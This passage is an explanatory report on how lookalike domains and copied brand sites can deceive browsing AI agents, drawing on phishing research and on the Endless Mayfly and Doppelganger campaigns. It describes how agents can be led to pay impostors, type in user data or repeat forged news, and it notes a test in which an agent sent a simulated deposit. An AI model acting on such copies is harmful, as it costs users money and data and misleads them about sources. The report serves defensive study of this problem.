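# Brand impersonation and lookalike domains as attacks on browsing AI agents

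## What is a lookalike site, and what does a browsing agent see of it?

Brand impersonation on the web means presenting a website as the work of an organisation that does not run it. The counterfeit site might copy a bank's logo, a shop's layout or a newspaper's masthead. Many impostors also register a lookalike domain, an address chosen so that people will mistake it for the organisation's own. Fraudsters built these sites to deceive people, but browsing agents can arrive at them too. A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them, by clicking, typing or paying, to carry out a user's request.

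*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents one such copy. The top sponsored result in a Google search for "rolling tv on wheels" advertised one for A$124.25. The ad's landing page redirected visitors to a different domain after about a second. There, a shop using the name of ALDI, the grocery chain, offered the television beside counters that falsely suggested stock was low. The shop called itself a "Trusted Store" and displayed four fake certifications. ALDI's Australian stores sold no such television. An agent told to buy one would have received the same pages in the same order. An agent asked for a news summary can be misled in a similar way if it opens a page with a newspaper's copied masthead and reports the contents as that newspaper's journalism.

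Nothing in the shop's design could settle who ran it. The address was better evidence, for anyone able to read it.

### Reading a web address

In the address `https://pay.shop.example.com/orders/1042?item=tv`, `https` is the scheme, which names the protocol for fetching the page. `pay.shop.example.com` is the host, `/orders/1042` is the path, and `?item=tv` is the query. A port number can follow the host, but addresses normally omit it when it is the default, which is 443 for https. Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port, so `https://www.example.com` and `https://www.example.com:1234` are two origins even though one owner controls both.

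The part of a host that someone owns is the registrable domain, which web.dev, Google's reference site for web developers, defines as a public suffix plus the one label before it. A label is a stretch of the host between dots, and a public suffix is an ending, such as `com`, under which people can register names. In `pay.shop.example.com`, the public suffix is `com` and the next label to the left is `example`, so the registrable domain is `example.com`. Whoever registered `example.com` can create `shop.example.com` or any other subdomain without anyone's permission.

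The procedure needs a list, because no program can work out from the name alone where the suffix ends. In `shop.example.co.uk` the suffix is `co.uk`, and a program that kept only the last two labels would return `co.uk` instead of `example.co.uk`. The Public Suffix List, which Mozilla volunteers maintain with submissions from domain registries, records these suffixes. Early browsers had no such list and made a similar mistake with cookies. A site could set a cookie for all of `co.uk`, and the browser would send it to every website registered there. The list also includes the domains of some hosting services, such as `github.io`, so `example.github.io` is a registrable domain of its own.

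The same steps show that the registrable domain of `https://www.example.com.example.net/example.com/orders` is `example.net`. The first `example.com` is part of the subdomain, and the second is part of the path. *Guidelines for URL Display*, from Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, warns that a website has complete control over its subdomains, path and query and may use them to misrepresent the registrable domain. It adds that over plain http, someone on the network can alter the page in transit, so even the registrable domain may not describe the true source. Https largely removes that risk, but the site's certificate confirms only the domain, not the honesty of its owner.

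### Kinds of lookalike domain

Suppose Harbour Bank, an invented company, uses the domain `harbourbank.example`. Typosquatting is registering misspellings of a known domain, such as `harbuorbank.example`. *DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2024) lists the usual typing errors: a missing dot, an omitted or added letter, two swapped letters, or a neighbouring key pressed by mistake.

Combosquatting leaves the brand name intact and joins other words to it, as in `harbourbank-accounts.example`. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) count a domain as combosquatting if it contains the trademark and none of five standard models of typing error could produce it. By that test, a "www" fused to the front of a name counts as typosquatting, since a user can type it by forgetting the dot. Typosquatting relies on typing errors, but nobody types an extra word by accident,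 so a combosquatting domain has to look plausible to somebody who reads it.

Homographs replace characters with others that look the same, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case l or the Cyrillic letter а for the Latin a. Chrome defends against some of these by displaying the name in Punycode, an encoded form that begins with `xn--`. It does this, for example, when a name consists entirely of Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones and has an ending that does not host many Cyrillic domains, according to Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*. Software that compares character codes finds two different names, because only the drawn letters look alike.

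A misleading subdomain puts the known domain in front of the site's actual domain, as in the `example.net` address above. Chiba and colleagues call this level-squatting and consider it particularly effective on phones, where the address bar may not show the whole name.

*Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) uses another name, "target-embedding squatting", for the use of a brand as a subdomain. Chiba and colleagues also catalogue rarer kinds of lookalike domain, including names that sound alike and familiar names with a different domain ending, and they note that one domain can combine several kinds.

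The counterfeit ALDI shop did not imitate ALDI's address at all. It used a throwaway name ending in `.shop`, so a check for lookalike domains alone would have passed it. Chromium's guidelines explicitly do not cover this problem. According to them, web security relies on people knowing which addresses belong to genuine organisations. When an agent does the browsing, the agent has to know this instead.

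### What reaches the agent

A language model cannot open a page by itself. Software around it, which researchers call the harness, fetches pages and carries out actions. Google's developer guide to computer use describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The application performs the action if the safety rules allow it, then sends back a new screenshot. The model returns another action, and the cycle continues until the task ends.

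*ScamWorld* contains a formal version. At step $t$ the website is in a state $s_t$, which covers its pages, forms, dialogs and session. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ of the current page only, and issues an action $a_t$. Then

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim Z(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}).$$

Here $P$ describes how the site responds to the action, and $Z$ describes what the agent can observe of the result. $Z$ matters most for impersonation because the agent has to infer who owns the site from what it observes. The harness developer decides whether that includes the site's address.

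Developers make that choice in different ways. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 popular open-source projects on GitHub and found that 67.7% represent pages as structured text and 39.8% use screenshots or rendered layouts, with some doing both. What an agent sees can also change as it works. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two stages. The model first decides whether to accept an address and, if it does, then visits and reads the page. An agent may therefore see only the address in the first stage and only the page in the second.

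Four formats are common, and each carries different evidence about who runs a page.

| Observation | What it contains | Evidence about who runs the page |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The pixels of the rendered page | Logo, colours, layout and visible names |
| Page text | The words on the page | Brand names, bylines and company details, as the page's creator wrote them |
| HTML | The page's source code, including parts that visitors do not see | The same words, plus image references and the destinations of links |
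| Accessibility tree | The browser's outline of headings, links, buttons and fields | The names and roles of those elements, with little of the visual design |

*TimeWarp* (2026) shows one old Wikipedia front page in three of these formats. The HTML includes the "HomePage" link's destination. The accessibility tree has only the link's name and the fact that it is clickable, and the screenshot has only the word. But the destination in the HTML is just a slash, which means "the front page of this site" on any domain, so it doesn't identify the domain.

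Developers have practical reasons for preferring one format to another. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single form field that took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. However, the tree relies on labels that a site's developers supply, and many sites leave some out, so some designs combine the tree with screenshots. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that a text representation may include from the start. The same would hold for a company name in small print at the foot of a page.

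None of the four formats necessarily includes the page's address, and the omission is easy to overlook in screenshots. A person looking at a browser window sees the address bar above the page. Google Fonts' glossary defines the viewport as the area that a website uses for display, without the tabs and address bar around it. MDN's *browsingContext.captureScreenshot command* describes a standard way for software to capture the viewport or the whole scrollable document, with the viewport as the default. Neither image includes the address bar. A screenshot of the entire desktop would include it if the browser was showing it.

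A harness can make up for this by sending the address separately, so two agents with the same model and task can receive quite different evidence. Google's sample code attaches the current URL as text to each new screenshot. OpenAI's developer guide has one sample that returns only a screenshot of the page and another that returns the page's text along with the tab's title and URL. In the main *ScamWorld* tests, the agents received a screenshot, the URL and a list of accessibility elements, and the researchers could hide the URL to measure its effect.

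### Signs that anyone can copy

A visual identity signal is a logo, masthead, layout, seal or byline that suggests who runs a page and that anyone can copy. A verifiable signal is evidence of identity that can be checked outside the page's content, such as the registrable domain or a cryptographic signature. An impostor can save a bank's logo from the bank's website in seconds, but cannot put a page on the bank's registrable domain without breaking into the bank's systems or taking over the domain.

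A browser's report that a page came from `example.com` gives the harness evidence of the page's origin, but the text "example.com" in the page's footer does not, because any site can include it. According to Chromium's guidelines, web content can usually imitate the entire browser interface, so an address displayed within the page area should not be trusted. An agent that works from screenshots therefore needs a way to tell which pixels came from the browser and which came from the website.

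An agent that has verified a page's domain may still not know whether that domain belongs to the brand shown on the page. The browser would have reported the `.shop` address of the counterfeit ALDI store accurately, but to conclude that the store was fake, an agent would also have needed to know which domains belong to ALDI and compare them with that address. Forged publisher cues, meaning a name, masthead, byline or address that falsely attributes content to a known publisher, raise the same difficulty. A newspaper's name at the top of an article is a reason to look up the newspaper's domain, but it doesn't establish that the newspaper published the article.

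### Impersonation and prompt injection

Much of the research on attacks against agents concerns prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. Impersonation instead misleads the agent about who it is dealing with, and need not involve any instruction to the agent. An agent that bought the television on the false ALDI site would have done what its user requested but paid the wrong party. *Harness Matters* tests the two separately, with one category for instructions embedded in web pages and another for deceptive interfaces and social engineering (the manipulation of trust to obtain money, data or access).

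Defences that look for hidden instructions can miss a lookalike site. Google's computer-use tool, for instance, has an optional scan of screenshots for hidden adversarial instructions. The scan would find none in a counterfeit shop with an ordinary checkout, where the only false thing may be the seller's name.

In practice, impersonation and prompt injection overlap. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and its *Understanding prompt injections* classifies prompt injection as a form of it. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) counts pretexting, in which an attacker poses as a legitimate party to obtain confidential information, among the threats to web agents. A copy of a bank's login page might also contain instructions addressed to AI systems, and *LoginTrap* (2026) studies prompt injections that take the form of phishing, the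 use of false pretences to collect passwords and similar secrets. If such a page would still deceive an agent with the instructions deleted, a defence against injection addresses only part of the problem.

### Three harms

The most direct harm occurs when the agent completes a checkout or transfer and the money goes to the impostor. On a reconstructed rental website in *ScamWorld*, an agent sent a simulated $150 deposit to a private owner, even though the page stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that people lost $442 billion to online fraud in one year, with shopping scams the most common type.

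A second harm is that an agent can disclose the user's data, and the user may not notice for some time. The agent can type a password, card number or home address into a counterfeit form, or grant access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A bank can sometimes stop or reverse a payment, but nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has it, and a stolen password gives the thief access until the owner changes it.

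The third harm is a false report attributed to a trusted publisher. Chromium's guidelines mention it alongside phishing and malware. They say a site may disguise its origin to win unwarranted trust for its information, and give "fake news" as the example. The agent does not have to click on anything for this to happen. It only has to read an article under a copied masthead and tell the user that the newspaper reported it. The user never sees the page's address, which might have exposed the forgery. This harm is harder to measure than the others. *ScamWorld* measures deception by a final action, such as a payment or the submission of a password, which the website's event log records. A false attribution does not appear in that log, so a researcher can find it only by comparing the agent's answer with the true source of the page.

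## What did earlier research find about lookalike domains and the people who meet them?

On 7 April 1999 an anonymous website carried a false report that another firm would soon buy PairGain Technologies for about twice its market value. The page copied the design of the Bloomberg news service. Someone posted a link on PairGain's Yahoo message board, and the share price rose 31% before it fell sharply. The link showed a numerical address instead of Bloomberg's name, but many readers accepted the story because the page looked right.

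Gabrilovich and Gontmakher (2002), in *The Homograph Attack*, retold this hoax to warn of a worse one. Standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in national alphabets, and several Russian letters look identical to Latin ones, so the next false story could also have an address that looked right. To demonstrate this, they registered a copy of Microsoft's domain with Russian letters in place of the c and the o. The paper makes an argument and gives this one demonstration, with no data on how many such domains existed or whether anyone visited them.

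### Counting lookalike domains

For *Cutting through the Confusion*, Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006) looked for homographs in real traffic by recording the web requests of 828 computers in a university computer science department for nine days. They generated lookalikes of every domain in the record and found that 399 were registered, but nobody in the department had visited any of them. Most showed advertisements, and the few that copied the real site were parodies or warnings about homographs. The sample was small and came from one department of computer scientists, so the absence of visits is weak evidence about the wider public.

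*Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) studied typosquatting on the 500 most popular websites. The researchers generated 28,179 names that a user might type by making a single error, and visited the ones that existed every day from April to October 2013. They found at least one malicious typosquatting domain for 477 of the 500 sites, but they counted pages that only carry advertisements or offer the domain for sale as malicious. The sample included three banks, each with more than 40 such domains. The researchers found no phishing page for any of the banks, though they point out that any of these domains could start hosting one at any time.

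A company can protect itself by registering likely misspellings of its domain before attackers do, but the owners of only 156 of the 500 sites had registered even one. A more recent study of Fortune 500 companies, cited in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, found that such coverage still varies widely.

Registering names in advance doesn't work against combosquatting, because nobody can list every word that an attacker might add to a brand. Kintis and colleagues therefore had to search 468 billion records from 2011 to 2016 of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. They found 2.7 million combosquatting domains for 268 trademarks popular in the United States, about 100 times the number of typosquatting domains.

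Of the 2.7 million combosquatting domains, only 21,173 (less than 1%) were known to be abusive, based on the blacklists, spam traps, malware feeds and attack reports that the researchers consulted. That figure is a minimum because blacklists are slow to add domains. A fifth of the abusive domains reached a public blacklist almost 100 days after they first appeared in DNS records. Nearly 60% of the abusive domains stayed in the records for more than 1,000 days. Attackers also easily obtained the certificates that https requires, and public logs listed 691,182 certificates for combosquatting domains.

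*Squatspotting* (Wung, Kranig and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent count. The researchers took 721 of the 1,000 most popular domains, leaving out very short names, and searched data from September 2024 for eight kinds of lookalike. They found 2.3 million candidates that resolved to a numerical address, of which about 608,000 answered a web request. Roughly 311,000 of those were parking pages, which show advertisements or offer the domain for sale. Another 230,000 were legitimate sites unrelated to the popular domain. The researchers classed 0.24% of the candidates as malicious, mostly based on Google's Safe Browsing blocklist. Nearly half of the candidates returned no page and gave no other clue to their purpose, so the true share could be higher.

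Data from Wung and colleagues also cast doubt on the hundredfold ratio between combosquatting and typosquatting. Among names that kept the original domain ending, they found 342,419 combosquatting domains and 46,511 names one edit away from the original, a ratio of about seven. Among names that also changed the ending, the one-edit names outnumbered the combosquatting domains, 1.1 million to 612,000. The two teams defined and searched for these groups differently, so neither ratio supports a general claim about the web.

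All these counts come from searches for domains that resemble famous ones, and they suggest that a resemblance between two addresses is weak evidence of fraud. Other researchers started from known attacks. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) collected about 690,000 phishing domains from blocklists covering July 2021 to October 2024. About 36% had a brand name in the domain or subdomain, and 26% had an altered version of one. Some domains were in both groups.

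Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, have the newest data. They studied 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses with many security scanners. They judged that attackers had created 1.36 million of these, and 8.4% of those contained a brand name. The share is lower than in the phishing data partly because the collection covers all kinds of malicious domains, including those that spread malware. The matching was also crude, since it counted any name containing "logi" as an imitation of Logitech, which would include every name containing "login". But a search for exact brand names also misses most misspellings.

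In both collections, most domains did not contain a brand name, so the counterfeit ALDI shop's throwaway `.shop` address was fairly typical. Blocklists catch some of these sites, but with a delay. Half of the attacker-created domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data were at least 60 days old when VirusTotal first recorded them. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection.

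### How people judged copied pages

A lookalike domain does no harm until someone trusts it. In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked which were real. On the 19 sites that were scored, 7 genuine and 12 fake, participants judged an average of 11.6 correctly. They probably did better than they would have at home, because they knew some sites were fake and had no other task than to find them.

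The errors went in both directions, as a selection of the sites shows.

| Site | Real or fake | Notable feature | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of the West | Fake | Two v's in place of the w in the domain | 91% |
| PayPal | Fake | Imitation address bar and security signs | 81% |
| E*Trade page for mobile users | Real | Another company's domain, plain design | 77% |
| Capital One login page | Real | Another company's domain, plain design | 50% |
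| Bank One login page | Real | No https, padlock picture in the page itself | 0% |

The Bank of the West copy deceived 20 of the 22 participants. Seventeen cited the page's content as a reason to trust it. Two mentioned a video of an animated bear, one of them because it "would take a lot of effort to copy", though it took no more effort to copy than the rest of the page. Six people clicked on a security company's seal, which opened a genuine certificate report about the real bank, but any website could link to that report. Only one person noticed that the address had two v's in place of the "w" in "West". One of those deceived was a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who had checked the address and thought part of it matched his memory.

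Five participants looked only at the page, never at the address bar or the rest of the browser. They had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9 out of 19. Their average was 7.6, while random guessing would average about 9.5. (The 40% error rate in the paper's abstract is the average for all 22 participants, though the abstract can be read as giving it for this group.) The best scorers got 18 right. One of them typed addresses by hand into a second browser window to compare the pages, and sometimes searched for the organisation.

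Dhamija and colleagues had asked people to concentrate on security, so they could not measure how people behave when they are busy with something else. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) gave 67 customers of one bank ordinary online errands, such as looking up the date of the last statement. Some used their own accounts and others played the part of a customer. The researchers made the connection look less safe at each of three successive logins. First they removed the signs of https. Then they put a maintenance notice in place of the picture each customer had chosen to help them recognise the bank's site. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing.

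All 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could verify entered their passwords when the https signs were missing. The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in if the picture was missing, but 58 of 60 did so, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. After the full-page warning, 30 of 57 still went ahead.

The address on the screen still had the bank's own domain, so the experiment tested missing security signs rather than lookalike domains. Everyone also saw the three changes in the same order, so the results cannot show how much better a warning works than a missing picture. Of the role-players, 63% ignored the final warning, compared with 36% of the account holders, who had their own money at stake. Rates from simulated tasks may therefore exaggerate how often people give in to real attacks.

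The address itself can also reassure people wrongly. In *Deceit and Deception*, a larger study in which people rated how authentic pages seemed, a deceptive address, such as a bank's name joined to an extra prefix, could still earn a high rating if it fitted the page's content, even when it looked odd. Third-party endorsement logos raised the ratings of pages with deceptive domains. Signs of https had some effect, but much less than a fitting address. Heavy emphasis on security made people trust a page less. So people compared the address with the page's content rather than using it to work out who owned the site.

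### Why browsers removed some signs and added warnings

For years, browser makers tried to help users by showing more evidence of a site's identity. The most ambitious attempt used extended validation certificates, which an issuer grants only after checking the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. Browsers showed the organisation's name and country beside the address.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether this display changed what people did. The researchers, who worked at Google, showed the display to one group of Chrome users and hid it from another during normal browsing. The experiment was many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study, according to the paper's abstract. Hiding the organisation's name left most measures of behaviour unchanged. If people had relied on the name, some of them should have hesitated when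 it disappeared.

According to Hunt's *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*, Chrome and Firefox both announced in August 2019 that they would stop displaying the name. The certificates continued to work. Callan (2019) objected in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* that browsers cannot protect people's privacy without establishing who runs the sites they visit. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells such certificates, but the objection does not depend on that. The experiment showed that people did not act on the name as Chrome displayed it, which leaves open whether the name would be useful to someone who read it.

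Chrome was also reducing its signs of https. Thompson and colleagues' slides show an address with a padlock and the word "Secure" in version 67, only a padlock from version 69, and eventually neither. They compare a dashboard light that reads "engine OK" with one that reads "check engine". Drivers soon stop noticing a light that is always on. Dhamija and colleagues had similarly written in 2006 that alerting people to an untrusted state mattered at least as much as marking a trusted one. By the time Chrome made the change, a padlock was also poor evidence that a site was honest, since lookalike sites could have one too.

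That left the address. Stark (2019), one of Thompson's co-authors, argued in *The URLephant in the Room* that it was not working well either, because many people rarely look at addresses or don't know how to interpret them. Some lookalikes would deceive an expert. In April 2017 the security enthusiast Xudong Zheng registered a version of Apple's domain written entirely in Cyrillic letters, and Malwarebytes' *Out of character* (2017) reports that some browsers displayed it without warning. Those browsers' defences missed names that used only one foreign alphabet.

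Browser makers responded by having software do more of the comparison. In 2019 Google added a warning to Chrome for addresses confusingly similar to those of sites the user had recently visited. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had suggested a similar warning in 2002. In their proposal, the browser would use a table of identical-looking letters to find registered names that resembled the requested one, and warn the user if necessary. Users do not have to notice a missing security indicator for such a warning to work, and it appears only when there is a specific reason for suspicion.

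### Which lessons apply to agents?

Attackers can copy a site's appearance just as easily when the visitor is an agent, because the copying depends only on the web page. The animated bear would look the same in an agent's screenshot as it did to the 22 participants. An agent that judged sites by their content alone would be in the same position as the five participants with the lowest scores.

Agents may also ignore security signs while they work, but this is less certain. Schechter's participants had tasks to finish, and checking the connection was not one of them. Agents are likewise asked to buy or find something, usually without being told to check who runs the site. But people overlook a padlock partly because their attention is limited, whereas a model may be given the address as text with every page. Experiments on people cannot show whether the model uses it.

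The studies of people are a poor guide to how well an agent could read an address. A program can tell two v's from a w, and it can extract the registrable domain exactly from every address, no matter how many pages it has already checked. This advantage comes from the code around the model. A model that has to read an address from a screenshot could confuse similar letters much as a person does.

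However, reading a domain name exactly doesn't establish who owns it. The genuine E*Trade and Capital One pages were on other companies' domains, so a strict comparison of brand and domain would have rejected both. If an agent relies on a record of a company's domains, that record would have to include the domains of the company's partners. The careful participant's method of searching for the organisation is easy to automate, but a sponsored search result led to the counterfeit ALDI shop.

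People may also vary more than copies of an agent do in how they judge a site. The 22 participants relied on at least five different combinations of clues, and one caught the two v's that the others missed. Thousands of users may run the same model with the same harness, so a counterfeit site that deceives one of those agents has a good chance of deceiving the rest.

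## Which impersonation campaigns are documented, and have they reached AI systems?

The PairGain hoax used a single copied page, but later operators copied many publishers at once and continued for years. Detailed public records exist for two of these campaigns, Endless Mayfly and Doppelganger. Endless Mayfly served Iranian interests from 2016. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, began in 2022 and was still active in October 2026. Both targeted human readers, and investigators have recorded no effect on browsing agents. There is much less evidence that impersonation has reached AI systems, and most of it comes from tests of chatbots.

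### Endless Mayfly

In November 2018 a stranger on Twitter sent Ali Al-Ahmed, a Washington expert on terrorism in the Gulf, a link to what looked like an article from Harvard's Belfer Center. It quoted a former head of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, as saying that Israel's defence minister had lost his job for being a Russian agent. The colours, typeface, logo and layout matched those of the center's website. Al-Ahmed had recently been the target of a phishing attack, so he looked more closely and found typing errors and an address ending in `.net` instead of the center's `.org`.

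Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019) traces one false article, which appeared on Reddit in 2017, to a network that the University of Toronto research group named Endless Mayfly. By following the domains and accounts connected to the article, the researchers found 135 false articles, 72 lookalike domains and 11 invented people who promoted the articles on Twitter. The operators copied The Guardian, Haaretz, Bloomberg, Politico, The Atlantic and the Belgian newspaper Le Soir, among others, as well as a German government website. Their domain names used misspellings, homographs and familiar names with a different ending, and they built their pages from the real sites' text and code.

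Once an article was circulating, the operators usually deleted it and redirected its link to the publisher they had impersonated. Anyone who clicked later arrived at the genuine website and could conclude that the publisher had withdrawn the story. For instance, a false Haaretz article claimed that relatives of Azerbaijan's president had invested $600 million in the Israeli stock exchange. When it disappeared, the Armenian outlet Armen Press accused Haaretz of removing a scandalous article on purpose. A user who checked an agent's source after such a deletion could be misled in the same way.

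The front pages of some lookalike domains also redirected to the real publishers. An agent that opened the front page to check whose site it was on would have ended up at the real newspaper's site, and would have had to notice that the domain had changed.

Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that Endless Mayfly was aligned with Iran. *Attributing Endless Mayfly* describes three kinds of evidence: the network's stories, its connections to other sites, and the findings of outside investigators. More than half of the legible headlines concerned Saudi Arabia, Iran's rival, and many articles invented quarrels between the Saudis and their allies. Websites that promote Iranian interests often repeated the articles, but they shared no registration details or IP addresses with Endless Mayfly. This evidence shows who benefited from the campaign more clearly than who ran it. Some early press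 reports had suggested that Russia might be responsible.

Few people seem to have read the copied pages. The researchers found 44 shortened links with public statistics, which had drawn 21,686 clicks. Three links accounted for 76.5% of the clicks, and automated accounts had promoted one of them. The total number of visits was probably higher, since people could also have reached the pages through other links.

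The campaign did more damage when journalists believed it. In June 2017 Reuters reported that six Arab countries had asked FIFA, football's governing body, to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. The story came from a counterfeit of The Local, a Swiss news site. The Jerusalem Post, the real Haaretz and other outlets repeated it, and Reuters later retracted its report. Until then, the false story was on Reuters' own domain, so checking the address would not have exposed it. An agent that summarises the news could also repeat a story from a counterfeit site.

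### Doppelganger

*Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gave the Russian campaign its name. The researchers, from the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, found copies of at least 17 publishers' websites, including those of Bild, The Guardian, the Italian news agency ANSA and the Ukrainian agency RBC. The operators bought more than 50 domains between May and September 2022, and the researchers found traces of about 80 false articles, videos and polls on them.

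The copies reproduced each publisher's exact design, usually at an address that kept the publisher's name but changed the ending, such as `example.net` instead of `example.com`. Only specific links led to the false articles, and most other addresses on the same domains sent visitors to the real publisher. Some articles were visible only from the country they targeted. People outside Germany who followed a German link found "Old Sultan", a tale by the Brothers Grimm. An agent running in a foreign data centre might therefore see a different page from its user at home, and an investigator who later tried to reconstruct what the agent had read might see a third.

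The copies also cited one another. In July 2022 a counterfeit RBC site polled its readers on whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Days later, a video on a counterfeit Bild site reported that 68% of Ukrainians wanted to live in Russia, and a counterfeit Spiegel site carried similar coverage. The polls were probably fake too. The researchers examined the code of polls on another Bild copy and found that the results had been written in before anyone voted, with percentages that added up to 95. Someone who looked for a second source for the story would have found one under another respected name, but the same operator ran both sites, so their agreement was not good evidence.

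#### Who ran it

Alaphilippe and colleagues had several reasons to suspect people in Russia, but did not formally attribute the campaign. A single operator managed the domains and had bought some of them through a Russian registrar, the videos came from computers with Russian settings, and every story matched Russian propaganda. But the researchers said they could not rule out that somebody had arranged all of this to incriminate Russia.

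The U.S. government seized 32 domains in September 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*. An affidavit alleged that three Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog, ran the campaign under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. The affidavit drew on the organisations' own meeting notes and project proposals. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) adds hacked correspondence between the Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency, which the investigative outlet The Insider had obtained. These internal documents are much stronger evidence than a computer's language settings, but an agent looking at a web page will never have them.

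Some of the seized domains imitated real publishers such as The Washington Post, while others belonged to news brands the campaign invented, such as Recent Reliable News. Figures for Doppelganger often count both kinds together. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 of the campaign's domains and classed about 60% as imitations of established publishers.

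#### After the seizures

In November 2024, after the seizures, the German research group CeMAS reported that the campaign was continuing in Germany despite countermeasures. DomainTools found that the operators had registered many new domains in September 2024, and that several of the campaign's invented brands had returned under the same name with a different domain ending. By 2026, unknown people had taken over one of the campaign's old domains and were using it to expose the organisation behind the campaign.

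The most recent wave began on 7 October 2026. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point. Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation for clients, judged with high confidence that Doppelganger was responsible, because the choice of publishers, the way links led to the copies and the social media promotion matched earlier waves. The articles carried forged bylines from Walla! and the news agency AFP and covered subjects including American support for Israel and the French presidential race. They appeared shortly before elections in Israel and the United States.

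The operators had registered the three domains in May 2025 and kept them in reserve for 17 months. By the time people first saw them, the domains were old enough to avoid the suspicion that new registrations commonly raise.

#### How many people it reached

Alaphilippe and colleagues called the first wave a sophisticated operation and a failure. Most of its Facebook engagement was fake likes the operators had bought. Real users mocked the posts, and one user congratulated the author on earning a bonus of 800 roubles. In October 2026, more than 1,000 automated accounts produced an estimated 150,000 reposts on X, but Alethea found little engagement from real people. By 10 October, X's account suspensions had left only about 38,000 of the reposts visible.

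Lyndell likewise reports more failures than successes. According to the hacked files, staff at the Social Design Agency compiled a folder for the Presidential Administration containing both reposts of their false stories and articles debunking them. They evidently thought exposure alone was worth reporting to their client, so the agency's own claims of influence deserve little trust.

One success in the folder was a false story about a yacht bought for Ukraine's president, which several American politicians repeated in 2023. The story ran in a Russian newspaper and on DC Weekly, a fake news site that used its own name. Lyndell uses "Doppelgänger" for all of the agency's work, including stories like this one. But the yacht story involved no copied publisher, so it isn't evidence that copying a publisher's website works.

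### Publishers' names without copied websites

An operator can also use a publisher's name without building a website. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) cites a count by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. NewsGuard found that three Russian campaigns published at least 906 false reports in the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. They impersonated Euronews most often, in 82 reports. The operators add a broadcaster's logo and on-screen graphics to a video, and sometimes a clone of a reporter's voice. The title of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives an 850% increase in the practice over the last year.

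When such a clip appears on a social network, the registrable domain belongs to the network, as it does for every genuine Euronews clip shared there. An agent therefore can't use the domain to tell them apart. It would be more useful to check which account first posted the clip and whether Euronews controls that account.

Some stories still start on copied websites and spread elsewhere. Early in 2026, a newly registered domain imitated the French website FranceSoir and published fabricated emails that linked President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard counted 38,000 posts on X about the claim, with 20.4 million views in total, though most of the people who saw a post may never have opened the counterfeit article. NewsGuard also says the real FranceSoir repeatedly publishes false stories, so an agent that correctly identified the publisher would still not have known whether to believe it.

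Language models have made the articles cheaper to produce. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reported that a Russian network called CopyCop was generating text with models it ran on its own machines and had started to impersonate media outlets.

### How an AI system could arrive at a copy

#### Search results and advertisements

The clearest documented case of impersonation through paid advertising is the sponsored Google result that led to the counterfeit ALDI shop. Google sold this advertisement even though its AI overview, the summary that appears with search results, correctly stated that ALDI did not sell a television on wheels. A shopping agent that read only the product listings would have missed that correction.

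Wu and colleagues documented this route but did not test it on agents. Their experiments begin with the agent already on the fraudulent site, so they do not measure how often an agent would choose such an advertisement over the other results.

Copied news sites can also appear in ordinary search results. Alethea's *Operation Doppelgänger* says Google had already indexed articles from the October 2026 copies. DomainTools found an account named "seoadmin" on one of the campaign's own sites, which suggests that someone was responsible for improving its search ranking.

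#### Links in messages and posts

Both news campaigns relied mainly on links posted on social media, and Endless Mayfly's invented people also sent links privately to journalists and activists. An agent that reads its user's messages or email would receive those private links too. The sender gives a reason to open the link, often after polite conversation, as Al-Ahmed's contact did. Neither campaign's published record includes an agent that followed one of its links.

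#### Wrong addresses from language models

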